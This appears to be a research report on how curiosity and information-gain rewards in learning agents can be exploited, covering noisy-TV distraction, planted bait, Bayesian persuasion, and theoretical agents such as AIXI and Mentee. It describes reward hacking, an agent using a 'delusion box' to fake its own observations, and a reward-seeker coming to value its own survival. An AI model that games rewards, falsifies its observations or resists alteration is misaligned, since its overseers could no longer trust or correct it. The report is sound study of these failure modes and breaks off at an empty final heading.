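# Adversarial exploitation of curiosity and information-gain objectives in agents

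## Curiosity and information gain as objectives, and what it means to exploit them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The reward is normally extrinsic, meaning that it comes from outside the agent and depends on the task, such as points in the game or a signal when a robot arm reaches its target. Many designers add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself when it meets something new, fails to predict what happens next, or learns. Researchers often call such agents curious.

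A curious agent goes where it expects novelty or information, so whoever controls these has some control over the agent. Noise that nobody designed can also capture it. Agents built on language models raise the same worry, because they may look for information their task does not need even though no designer rewarded them for it. The term epistemic drive means a tendency to seek information beyond what the assigned task needs, whether a designer rewards it directly or the agent acquires it in training.

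### Why designers reward exploration

A learning agent usually starts with more or less random actions and repeats those that led to reward. According to Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, this works when reward follows almost every action but fails when reward comes only after a long and specific sequence, because the agent never finds anything to repeat. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random player picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The difficulty grows quickly with the distance to the reward. On a well-known test problem consisting of a chain of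 states, one common form of random exploration needs training time exponential in the number of states, as Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) note in *VIME*.

Intrinsic reward gives an agent something to learn from before it reaches the task's own rewards. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) rewarded an agent for reaching rarely seen screens in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues' best agent, which used a different bonus, often found 22.

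The agent maximises a weighted sum, which Hou, An and Du (2025) write in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* as

r = rₑ + β·rᵢ

where rₑ is the extrinsic reward, rᵢ the intrinsic reward and β a number the designer picks. With β at zero the agent ignores novelty. The larger β is, the more task reward the agent will give up for it. Bellemare and colleagues settled on 0.05 after a coarse search; Houthooft and colleagues write η for the same weight and describe it as controlling "the urge to explore". The form is still current. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a separate model to judge how unfamiliar an experience is, then adds that score to the task reward with a weight β.

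The larger β is, the more easily an attacker can distract the agent from its task. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the agent needs 50 steps to finish it, and the agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.99. At the start, the task is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. A source beside the agent that yields an intrinsic reward of 1 on every step, forever, is worth β/(1 − 0.99), or 100β. At β = 0.05 that is 5, about eight times the value of the task, so the agent stays by the source. The designer would have to cut β to about 0.006 for the agent to choose the task.

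A bonus can therefore change which behaviour is best, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) both warn. This can happen without noise or an adversary. *ELLA* (2021) describes an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal because it could repeatedly collect an extra reward meant to help it. Burda and colleagues' agent, once it had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such risky moments were rare in its experience. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) call this reward hacking, meaning that the composite reward rises while the real one suffers. They prove that bonuses resist it if they reward increases in some quantity and penalise decreases, so that a loop earns nothing. The bonuses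 in common use do not have this form.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can fail to predict a coin toss for two reasons. It may not know whether the coin is fair. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data (here, more tosses) would reduce. Or it may know that the coin is fair and still be unable to predict the next toss. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and which no amount of data would reduce. A good curiosity reward should depend only on epistemic uncertainty.

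*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model and the context, and that changing either can turn one kind into the other. For example, the order of a stacked deck is random to the player but known to the cheat who arranged it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a sharper objection, that some ignorance will not shrink with any amount of the data the agent already receives, though a single sample from elsewhere would end it. This report keeps the usual definitions, but the objection matters for exploitation because whoever holds the missing sample has leverage over an agent that cannot remove its ignorance by collecting more of the same data.

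### Six intrinsic rewards

In the formulas below, s is the current state, a the action and s′ the state that follows.

The most direct reward pays for prediction error, the gap between what the agent's model predicted and what it then observed. Raw images are poor material for this. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves in a breeze: the agent will never predict every pixel, so it would stay curious about the leaves for ever, though they have no bearing on it. Their agent first compresses each image into a list of features φ. One network learns the features by guessing, from two successive images, which action the agent took in between, and this training gives no weight to things the agent neither affects nor feels. A second network predicts the next features, φ̂(s′), and the reward is

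rᵢ = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

with η here a scaling constant. A robot that expects a door to swing and finds that it slides earns a large reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, state the same idea as surprisal, −log p(φ(s′) | s, a), which is large when the model gave the outcome a low probability. They also found its weak point: an agent that can itself cause randomness can go on rewarding itself without getting anywhere.

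A novelty bonus based on visit counts pays for states the agent has seldom met:

rᵢ = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits. A tourist who always takes the street walked least often behaves this way. The fourth visit earns half as much as the first, and the hundredth a tenth. In a video game almost no screen recurs exactly, so Bellemare and colleagues replaced N with a pseudo-count. They train a model that assigns each screen a probability, ρ before the agent sees the screen and ρ′ after it has seen the screen once more, and compute N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). If one more sighting barely changes the probability, the screen counts as familiar, even when the agent has only seen others like it.

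Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues in their paper of that name, gets at novelty by a stranger route. A network f with random, frozen weights turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce that list from the agent's experience. The reward is the second network's error:

rᵢ = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

If a clerk has learned the arbitrary codes of the files in daily use and comes across a code they don't know, it probably belongs to a file that hardly anyone opens. The target contains no randomness, since f always returns the same output for the same input.

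Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models on different random samples of the agent's experience and pay for the spread of their predictions:

rᵢ = Varₖ[fₖ(s, a)]

When several models that predict the same outcome disagree, their disagreement shows that there is something left to learn about it. If the outcome is pure noise, the models should all come to predict the average, so their disagreement fades even though each model's error stays high.

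Bayesian information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If p(θ) is the agent's belief in a hypothesis θ about how the world works, and p(θ | s′) its belief after the observation, the reward is the KL divergence between them:

rᵢ = Σ p(θ | s′)·log₂[p(θ | s′)/p(θ)]

summed over the hypotheses. Take a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The first tail settles the matter and yields exactly one bit. Every later toss yields nothing, although each still carries one bit of surprisal. For large neural networks nobody can compute this sum exactly. Houthooft and colleagues approximate it with a network that keeps a probability distribution over its own weights, and Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, derive an approximation from the disagreement of an ensemble.

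Learning progress is the rate at which prediction error falls:

rᵢ = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

where eₙ is the error before an update of the model and eₙ₊₁ the error after it. A pianist who practises whichever piece is improving fastest follows this rule, and drops both the piece already mastered and the one that is hopeless. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way to measure it was known. Hou and colleagues now do so with a second network, which estimates what the previous version of the model would have got wrong.

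### Where reward and knowledge come apart

Even an agent that perfectly maximised a curiosity reward might learn less than it could. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this with an imaginary machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, and it can observe the alarm in both. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. In play, the display responds to each button press with digits and colours drawn by a rule the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that maximises discounted surprisal chooses play whatever its discount factor, and an agent with a count bonus chooses play over any horizon of 64 steps or more. An agent that maximises discounted information gain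 chooses inspection.

How the agent measures belief change also matters. In another of their examples, the agent can learn four hidden bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. With KL divergence, the agent prefers to learn all four. With two other measures, it prefers the three, at least if it is patient, because several small changes in belief add up to more than one large one. An informant could keep such an agent engaged for longer by giving it answers in instalments.

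Information gain therefore rewards an agent only for what it learns, whether or not that helps with the task. Lidayan and colleagues value information only so far as it helps the agent earn task reward later. A page of new, true facts about an unrelated subject may be worth nothing by that measure and still earn an information-gain agent full reward. A person can exploit this by supplying real information that is irrelevant to the task, but not by supplying noise, which teaches the agent nothing.

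### Three sources and two outcomes

The simplest source of exploitation is noise that nobody designed. The usual example is the noisy TV, which traps an agent rewarded for surprise by producing endless unpredictable observations. An adversary may also plant an object or message as bait for an agent looking for information. Finally, a party that controls information the agent lacks may trade or withhold it.

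Distraction only wastes the agent's time or computation. Steering makes the agent take an action or reach a state that the adversary chose.

| Source | Distraction | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Noise nobody designed | A passenger watches rain run down the window and misses the stop. | None, since nobody has chosen an action. |
| Planted content | A pupil leaves an unsolvable puzzle on a rival's desk the night before an exam. | A thief drops a memory stick labelled "salaries" in a car park, and an employee plugs it into a company computer. |
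| A party that trades or withholds information | An official promises an applicant news every week until the deadline for an appeal has passed. | A website shows a quiz result only to visitors who enter a phone number. |

Steering an agent is harder than distracting it, because the adversary must link the reward to one chosen action rather than just provide a source that keeps generating reward. Distraction is also usually less harmful, unless the agent's job was to keep watch.

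The same techniques can be used without ill intent. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, describe how a novelist leads readers from one question to the next by holding back each answer for a few pages. In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues ran agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments. One version scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging novelty to draw players through a game. If so, the agents were following the novelty the designers had arranged, and scored points as a by-product. In a few games, where the score had little to do with exploration or the agent explored badly, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

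Attackers who use curiosity rewards in their own tools, to search for weaknesses in other systems, are a different subject.

### Three things called curiosity

Ady and colleagues call curiosity an umbrella term. Psychologists, for instance, distinguish the desire for one particular piece of information from the search for any stimulation that relieves boredom. For artificial agents, the source of the information-seeking matters more.

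An agent's curiosity may come from an explicit reward term, such as the six above. An engineer can then read in the code what the agent is rewarded for, and can sometimes prove how it will behave.

Curiosity may instead be a disposition acquired in training. The agent looks into things because doing so led to reward during training, or because it learned from the writings of people who do, and the habit persists where it is no longer useful. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes something similar in evolution: curiosity brings an animal no immediate advantage, but it leads to skills that do. Researchers have to find out by experiment what such a disposition responds to, because no formula defines it.

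An agent may also seek information only because it serves the task, as when a traveller checks a timetable and stops reading once the train is found. This is not an epistemic drive, though it can look just like one from outside. Aubret and colleagues mention two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. A teacher who saw only the finished pages could not tell them apart. To test the agent fairly, an experimenter could offer it information that cannot help with the task and see whether it still spends effort on that information.

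Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others without argument. The proof that a surprisal-maximising agent picks the play mode depends on its reward formula, and a language model trained to complete tasks has no such formula. Evidence from language models is just as weak a basis for conclusions about curiosity-driven agents. Suppose an assistant opens a planted file because the file's name falsely suggests that it holds a password the task requires. The same trick would work on an agent with no curiosity. To show an epistemic drive, an experimenter would have to show that the assistant also opens the file when it already has the password, or when nothing about the file suggests any use for it.

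## What theory says about ideal agents that seek knowledge

When a curious agent gets stuck, the cause may be the reward its designer chose or the poor model it learned, and experiments rarely separate the two. Theorists avoid this problem by studying ideal agents, which update their beliefs and plan without error. The standard one is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, updates those weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful to study because its weaknesses can come only from its objective or its initial beliefs.

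*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces AIXI's reward with knowledge. The resulting agent needs no teacher to give it rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world completely.

### Surprise or information

Such an agent holds a set of hypotheses about how the world works. Write w(ν) for its belief in a hypothesis ν, and ν(e) for the probability that ν gives to an observation e. The agent's own prediction is the weighted average

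ξ(e) = Σ w(ν)·ν(e)

The entropy-seeking agent, or Shannon agent, receives the surprisal of each observation, −log₂ ξ(e), as its reward, so it picks the actions whose outcomes it finds hardest to predict. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defined an information-seeking agent, or KL agent, whose only reward is information gain. Its expected gain before acting is Σ w(ν)·KL(ν‖ξ).

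A simple identity connects the two:

expected surprise = expected information gain + expected noise

The noise is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. A deterministic world has no noise, and there the entropy-seeking agent and the KL agent want the same thing from the next observation. Aslanides (2016) reports in *AIXIJS* a proof that the entropy-seeking agent does as well as possible by its own measure in such worlds. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that in a world with randomness, noise distracts this agent from telling hypotheses apart. The KL agent does not count noise as information, and Orseau and colleagues show that it even learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes.

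A coin of unknown bias shows the difference. Suppose the agent thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the coin is in fact fair. On the first flip the agent gives heads a probability of ½, so either result carries 1 bit of surprise. The expected information gain is only 0.28 bits, because the flip would still carry 0.72 bits of noise on average if the agent knew the bias. The expected gain falls to about 0.06 bits by the tenth flip and about 0.007 by the hundredth, while the surprise stays near 1 bit. Over 100 flips the entropy-seeking agent collects a little over 100 bits of reward, while the KL agent can expect about 2.7. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work through a similar case in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and find that the gain from one more try is inversely proportional to the number of tries so far.

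Aslanides tested both agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of them in a web browser. In the "Hooked on noise" experiment, the agent starts in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, next to a tile that shows random symbols. Aslanides made the set of symbols so large that each one was less likely than anything the agent expected to meet elsewhere. The entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the tile. So did a variant, the Square agent, whose reward for a rare event has an upper limit. The KL agent ignored the tile and explored the maze normally.

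In a separate test without a noise tile, the only source of randomness in the maze was a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. When the agents modelled each tile independently, the KL agent had visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles after 200 steps, the Square agent 86.9% and the Shannon agent 72.7%. Noise may not explain all of the difference between the agents, because the planning method in AIXIjs works poorly when rewards have no upper limit.

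Aslanides then gave the agents a different model, in which they knew that the maze held exactly one dispenser. Once the two entropy-seeking agents found it, they stayed on it for the rest of the run, because nothing else in the maze was still unpredictable. They collected more reward than an agent built to maximise reward, although reward was not part of their objective. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeker did so badly, and considered that there might be a bug. Because the entropy-seekers went to the dispenser only for its randomness, anyone who controls where the noise is can steer such an agent to a chosen place, as well as distract it.

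### When there is only so much to learn

An adversary would have to keep supplying real information to hold the KL agent's attention. Whether it could do this forever depends on the agent's initial beliefs. The expected gain from each flip of the coin never reaches zero, and the total grows without limit, but very slowly. A million flips yield about 9.4 bits. An adversary could do much better by offering a new coin with an unknown bias for every flip, since each flip would then yield 0.28 bits.

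The total information an agent can expect to gain is finite if it considers a countable set of hypotheses and its prior (its initial beliefs) has finite entropy. Entropy here measures the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so an agent with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses has 10 bits of it. The agent can expect its observations to remove some of this uncertainty, but no more than it started with. This argument is central to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), which writes the expected gains as a long sum in which nearly all the terms cancel and shows that the total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. The same holds when the agent considers every computable environment, provided that the prior weights fall off fast enough as the environments get more complicated. Under such a prior, the fresh coins also eventually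 stop attracting the agent, because it expects to find the rule that generates their biases.

This bound is weaker against an adversary because it limits the average gain across the worlds the agent thought possible, weighted by their prior probabilities. Since no gain is negative, a world with prior probability p can yield at most the entropy divided by p. If the agent has 10 bits of uncertainty and gave the adversary's actual scheme one chance in a million, the limit is 10 million bits. The proof therefore does not rule out a scheme that the agent found very implausible holding its attention for a very long time.

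If the agent gave the scheme no chance at all, there is no limit. For example, an agent might consider only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time or that it lands tails 90% of the time. It starts at even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An adversary who controls the coin alternates heads and tails forever, starting with heads. After each head the agent is 90% sure that the coin favours heads, and after each tail it is back to even odds. It never stops watching because it always expects to learn something from the next flip (0.53 bits at even odds and 0.21 bits otherwise), although it actually learns nothing.

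The agent would escape if it had also considered the hypothesis of strict alternation and given it a chance of one in a million. Each further pair of flips would then multiply the odds of that hypothesis by about 11, and after six pairs the agent would think it more likely than not. The defence is therefore to have considered the trick beforehand, even as a remote possibility. An ideal agent that considers every computable environment has considered a great many tricks, far more than real agents do. But even it has not considered an adversary who can predict its choices exactly, because neither the agent nor anything that simulates it is computable.

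The bound also limits only the amount of information, not what the agent will do to get it. A single bit may be enough to draw an agent through a particular door if nothing else nearby is as informative, so even a perfectly calibrated agent that seeks a finite amount of information can be steered.

### Agents that want reward and information

Two theoretical agents combine a task with periods of exploration. One is BayesExp, which Lattimore designed. It normally maximises reward, but according to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), it switches to behaving like the KL agent when the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold ε, which shrinks over its lifetime. It does this for one "effective horizon", the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the total discount weight on the future remains.

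With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.05, BayesExp explores for 299 steps without regard to reward. At a threshold of 0.01, it explores for 459. Because the threshold falls as the agent ages, a smaller information gain is enough to lure an older agent into exploring, and it then explores for longer. Without an adversary this does little harm, since an older agent has less left to learn and seldom meets a gain above the threshold. But an adversary could hold back a supply of real information and use it late in the agent's life.

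The other agent is Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), introduced by Cohen and colleagues in 2019. Inq considers information-gathering expeditions of every length, and the more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to take the next step. It decides at random at each step whether to continue, so to finish a ten-step expedition it must choose to go on ten separate times. This makes Inq harder to detain than BayesExp, but Cohen and colleagues write that it "gets distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness", which an adversary might exploit.

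### The delusion box

An advanced agent might be able to tamper with its own observations, for example by rewiring its camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace what it would have seen with anything it likes. They ask what four ideal agents would do with it.

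| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Shows itself the maximum reward for ever |
| Goal-seeker | The chance of observing that it has reached its goal | Shows itself the observations that count as success, if this is quicker than succeeding |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a predictable sequence and never sees the world again |
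| Knowledge-seeker | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Does not rely on it |

The reinforcement learner will use the box even without being certain that it exists. If it could earn an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box once the probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds. Aslanides built a small version of this case, with a tile on which a reward-seeking agent could alter its own observations. The agent searched for the dispenser as intended until the tile came within its six-step planning horizon. It then went straight to the tile and did nothing useful afterwards.

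The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because it writes the box's program, so the output teaches it nothing. Watching the box can at best confirm that a box exists. Many possible worlds contain a box, and the agent has to look outside it to find out which one it lives in. Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeker behaves as designed, and that it "may be best suited" to serve as a general artificial intelligence. They argue this only for a version that already knows how its environment works, and claim only that it "will not consistently use" the box. They expect a version that has to learn how its environment works to behave the same way.

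Their conclusion depends on the kind of knowledge-seeker they chose, an entropy-seeking agent that picks actions "to maximize the entropy of the inputs". This choice is reasonable in their setting, where every environment is a deterministic program and each surprise rules some programs out. Near a source of real randomness, the same agent would do what the Shannon agent did in AIXIjs. Using the KL agent instead is an easy fix, because it also learns nothing from a program it wrote itself, so the argument about the box works at least as well.

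A larger problem is that the agent controls this box. If a stranger programmed it instead, the agent wouldn't know what would come out, so the output would be informative, if only about the stranger. A historian can similarly learn from forged letters that would teach the forger nothing. An ideal agent would consider that the output might be false and wouldn't necessarily believe it, but would still earn its reward for reading it. The agent can therefore be a very good target for deception by others, even if it never deceives itself.

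Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. Under plausible conditions, the reinforcement learner comes to care only about survival, because once it has the delusion box, only a change to its code can reduce its reward. The knowledge-seeker does not, since it learns nothing from survival alone, but it becomes more timid because it must stay intact to keep learning. An adversary that can credibly threaten to alter the agent therefore has a second way to influence it, without offering any information.

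### Why an agent that misses nothing tries everything

Collecting information is often dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that an agent cannot avoid this danger if it is guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that in every computable environment, its expected future reward comes ever closer to the best still possible from wherever it has ended up. Inq has this guarantee, while BayesExp has a weaker form in which only the average over time has to come close.

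The theorem rests on one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action leads towards near-maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Inaccessible means roughly that the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of bringing the event about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The second outcome is called incapacitation because an agent with real power in the world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

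The proof is by contradiction. Suppose red buttons keep appearing throughout the agent's endless life, but it only ever presses five. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one except that the sixth press brings maximal reward forever. Since the agent never presses a sixth time, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world it repeatedly passes up maximal reward and, by the No Heaven assumption, earns substantially less. This violates the guarantee, which covers every computable world, including the second one. The agent must therefore press red buttons infinitely often, and the same argument applies to any other routine it could follow, however long.

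If each press destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% after a thousand presses and about 0.005% after ten thousand.

AIXI avoids this because it has no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never switches to 1. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103. A sensible agent then gives up on it, but an agent with the guarantee must keep trying it.

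Giving up exploration also carries a risk. Aslanides reproduces a theorem that for almost any fixed policy that earns at least some reward, there is a prior under which AIXI will never depart from it. If the agent believes from the start that anything else leads to disaster, it never collects the evidence that would prove it wrong. Whoever sets such an agent's initial beliefs can therefore make it too afraid to explore, just as someone can use bait to steer a curious agent.

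### When an adversary places the dangerous options

Cohen and colleagues describe the destruction as accidental, and their model contains no adversary. But the theorem covers any event, including the agent unlocking a door for a thief. The thief only has to keep the door in the agent's way, keep it recognisable, and ensure that the agent's attempt to unlock it always has some minimum chance of working. An agent with the guarantee will then unlock it with probability 1. The thief can thus steer the agent without bait, relying mostly on the agent's own thoroughness.

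However, the theorem puts no limit on how long the agent might take, which could be longer than the age of the universe. A thief could use bait to make Inq act sooner, because Inq is more likely to take a course of action the more it expects to learn from it. A note promising that the room behind the door holds the answer to some open question would make Inq more likely to open the door, if Inq gave the note any credence.

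The theorem also does not apply directly to any existing agent, because no computer could run an agent with this guarantee for all computable environments. Most work in reinforcement learning instead assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it can undo every mistake. This assumption is harmless in a game that restarts, but it excludes the cases an adversary would look for, in which a mistake cannot be undone.

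Orseau and colleagues show that the pure KL agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. It has a reason to, since an agent stuck in a trap stops learning. But it can avoid only the traps it expects, so an adversary would disguise the trap as a good source of information.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human, who picks the next action. Otherwise, it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs. The probability that it hands over control depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor's choices, both about the environment and about how the mentor behaves. They assume that Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. They then prove that, in the long run, Mentee's probability of handing over control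 falls to zero and its performance at least matches the mentor's.

They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp and a third exploring agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it learned where the rewards were and went back to them. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

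When a source promises a lot of information, Mentee calls its mentor, who decides whether to go near it. An adversary can therefore use bait to waste the mentor's time, but cannot use the agent's curiosity to pick its next action. This protection depends on the mentor recognising the bait or at least having no interest in it. It also covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues note that Mentee may still end up in a disaster while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen, so an adversary could disguise the trap as a reward instead. Mentee also gives up the stronger guarantee, because it does not try everything and may never find an option that its mentor would not have tried.

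### Would a "maximally curious" AI be safe?

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious" one. He said that an AI that tried above all to understand the universe would want humanity to survive, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. He objected that developers do not know how to reliably give an AI any chosen goal, including curiosity. He also doubted that curiosity would be a safe goal even if they could. An AI might find people interesting but find other uses of the planet's resources more interesting. Finding a creature interesting also does not guarantee treating it well. Biologists' fascination with fruit flies, for example, does little to benefit the flies.

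The theory gives some support to Musk's argument, because a KL agent that plans ahead has a reason not to destroy anything it has not finished studying, just as it has a reason to avoid traps it can foresee. But the theory gives more support to Alexander's argument. The coin was worth 0.28 bits on the first flip and almost nothing by the hundredth, and nothing in the agent's objective would make it care about the coin after that. People are far harder to predict than coins, so the agent would stay interested in them for longer, but only while it had more to learn from them. Both men were concerned with what a curious AI would want for itself, but its curiosity would also let others manipulate it, since anyone who knew something it did not could get it to do things in exchange for that information.

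## What theory says about information offered by someone with an aim

The ideal agents in the previous section mostly explore worlds where nobody decides what they will find. Economists study situations where someone who knows something chooses what to reveal, when, and on what terms. Their models usually start with a receiver who wants information only to make better decisions, which provides a baseline for how much an adversary can achieve when there is no curiosity to exploit.

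### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If the agent acts at once, the best it can expect is

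V₀ = maxₐ Σ p(s)·U(a, s)

where p(s) is the probability of state s and U(a, s) is the value of taking action a in that state. If it first observes a result e, it can expect

V₁ = Σ p(e)·maxₐ Σ p(s | e)·U(a, s)

V₁ is never smaller than V₀, because the agent could always ignore the result and do what it would have done without it. The difference, V₁ − V₀, is the value of the information. It is above zero only if some possible result would change the agent's choice. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that if one source is a blurred version of another, every such agent does at least as well with the sharper one.

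Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, objects that the theorem's conclusion is false as a general claim. It does depend on several premises. One is that getting the information requires no money, time or risk, and an adversary can impose any of these. The agent must also know how the source produces its results, or it will give them the wrong weight. A source can break this premise by forging results, or by secretly running ten tests and showing only the most favourable. Finally, other people must not react to the agent's search for information. A traveller who asks a taxi driver how far it is to the airport gets a true answer for free, but the driver now knows that the traveller is new in town and can charge more.

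### The prosecutor and the judge

An adversary can also steer an agent without breaking any of these premises. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full outcome, and the judge knows what he chose.

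If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Half the defendants it implicates are guilty, so a "guilty" result raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. (If she didn't, he could implicate very slightly fewer innocent people.) She therefore convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

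The table shows the outcomes for 100 defendants. In the last row, the prosecutor breaks the rules by writing "guilty" on every report, and the judge believes the reports come from a perfect investigation.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The whole truth | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best honest choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
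| False reports that the judge believes | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

When the prosecutor chooses the investigation and reports its result honestly, the judge gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as with no information. Good's theorem guarantees that she can do no worse, because the information is free, she knows how the prosecutor produced it, and nobody reacts to her reading it. Steering therefore need not harm the receiver, but it can still harm others, in this case the 30 innocent people who go to prison. It would also be hard to detect from the judge's record, since she gets as many verdicts right as before.

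Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can gain by steering the receiver whenever she would not already do what he wants and a slight change in her beliefs would not alter her choice. But the sender must be able to commit to reporting honestly. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that if the prosecutor could say anything he liked, the judge would ignore him and always acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no sender gains more without this commitment than with it. Their examples of commitment include the legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused and the requirement that researchers publicly register a drug trial before they begin it. A source with a reputation for honesty therefore has more power than a known liar to steer a receiver who understands the situation.

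The judge could protect herself by committing in advance to convict only if the probability of guilt reaches a higher level t. Her possible beliefs must average out to her prior of 0.3, so the prosecutor can raise her belief to t with probability at most 0.3/t. At t = 0.9, he gets 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and she gets about 97 verdicts right. But she would have to acquit even when the evidence put the probability of guilt at 80% and convicting was more likely to be right.

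### Paying in instalments

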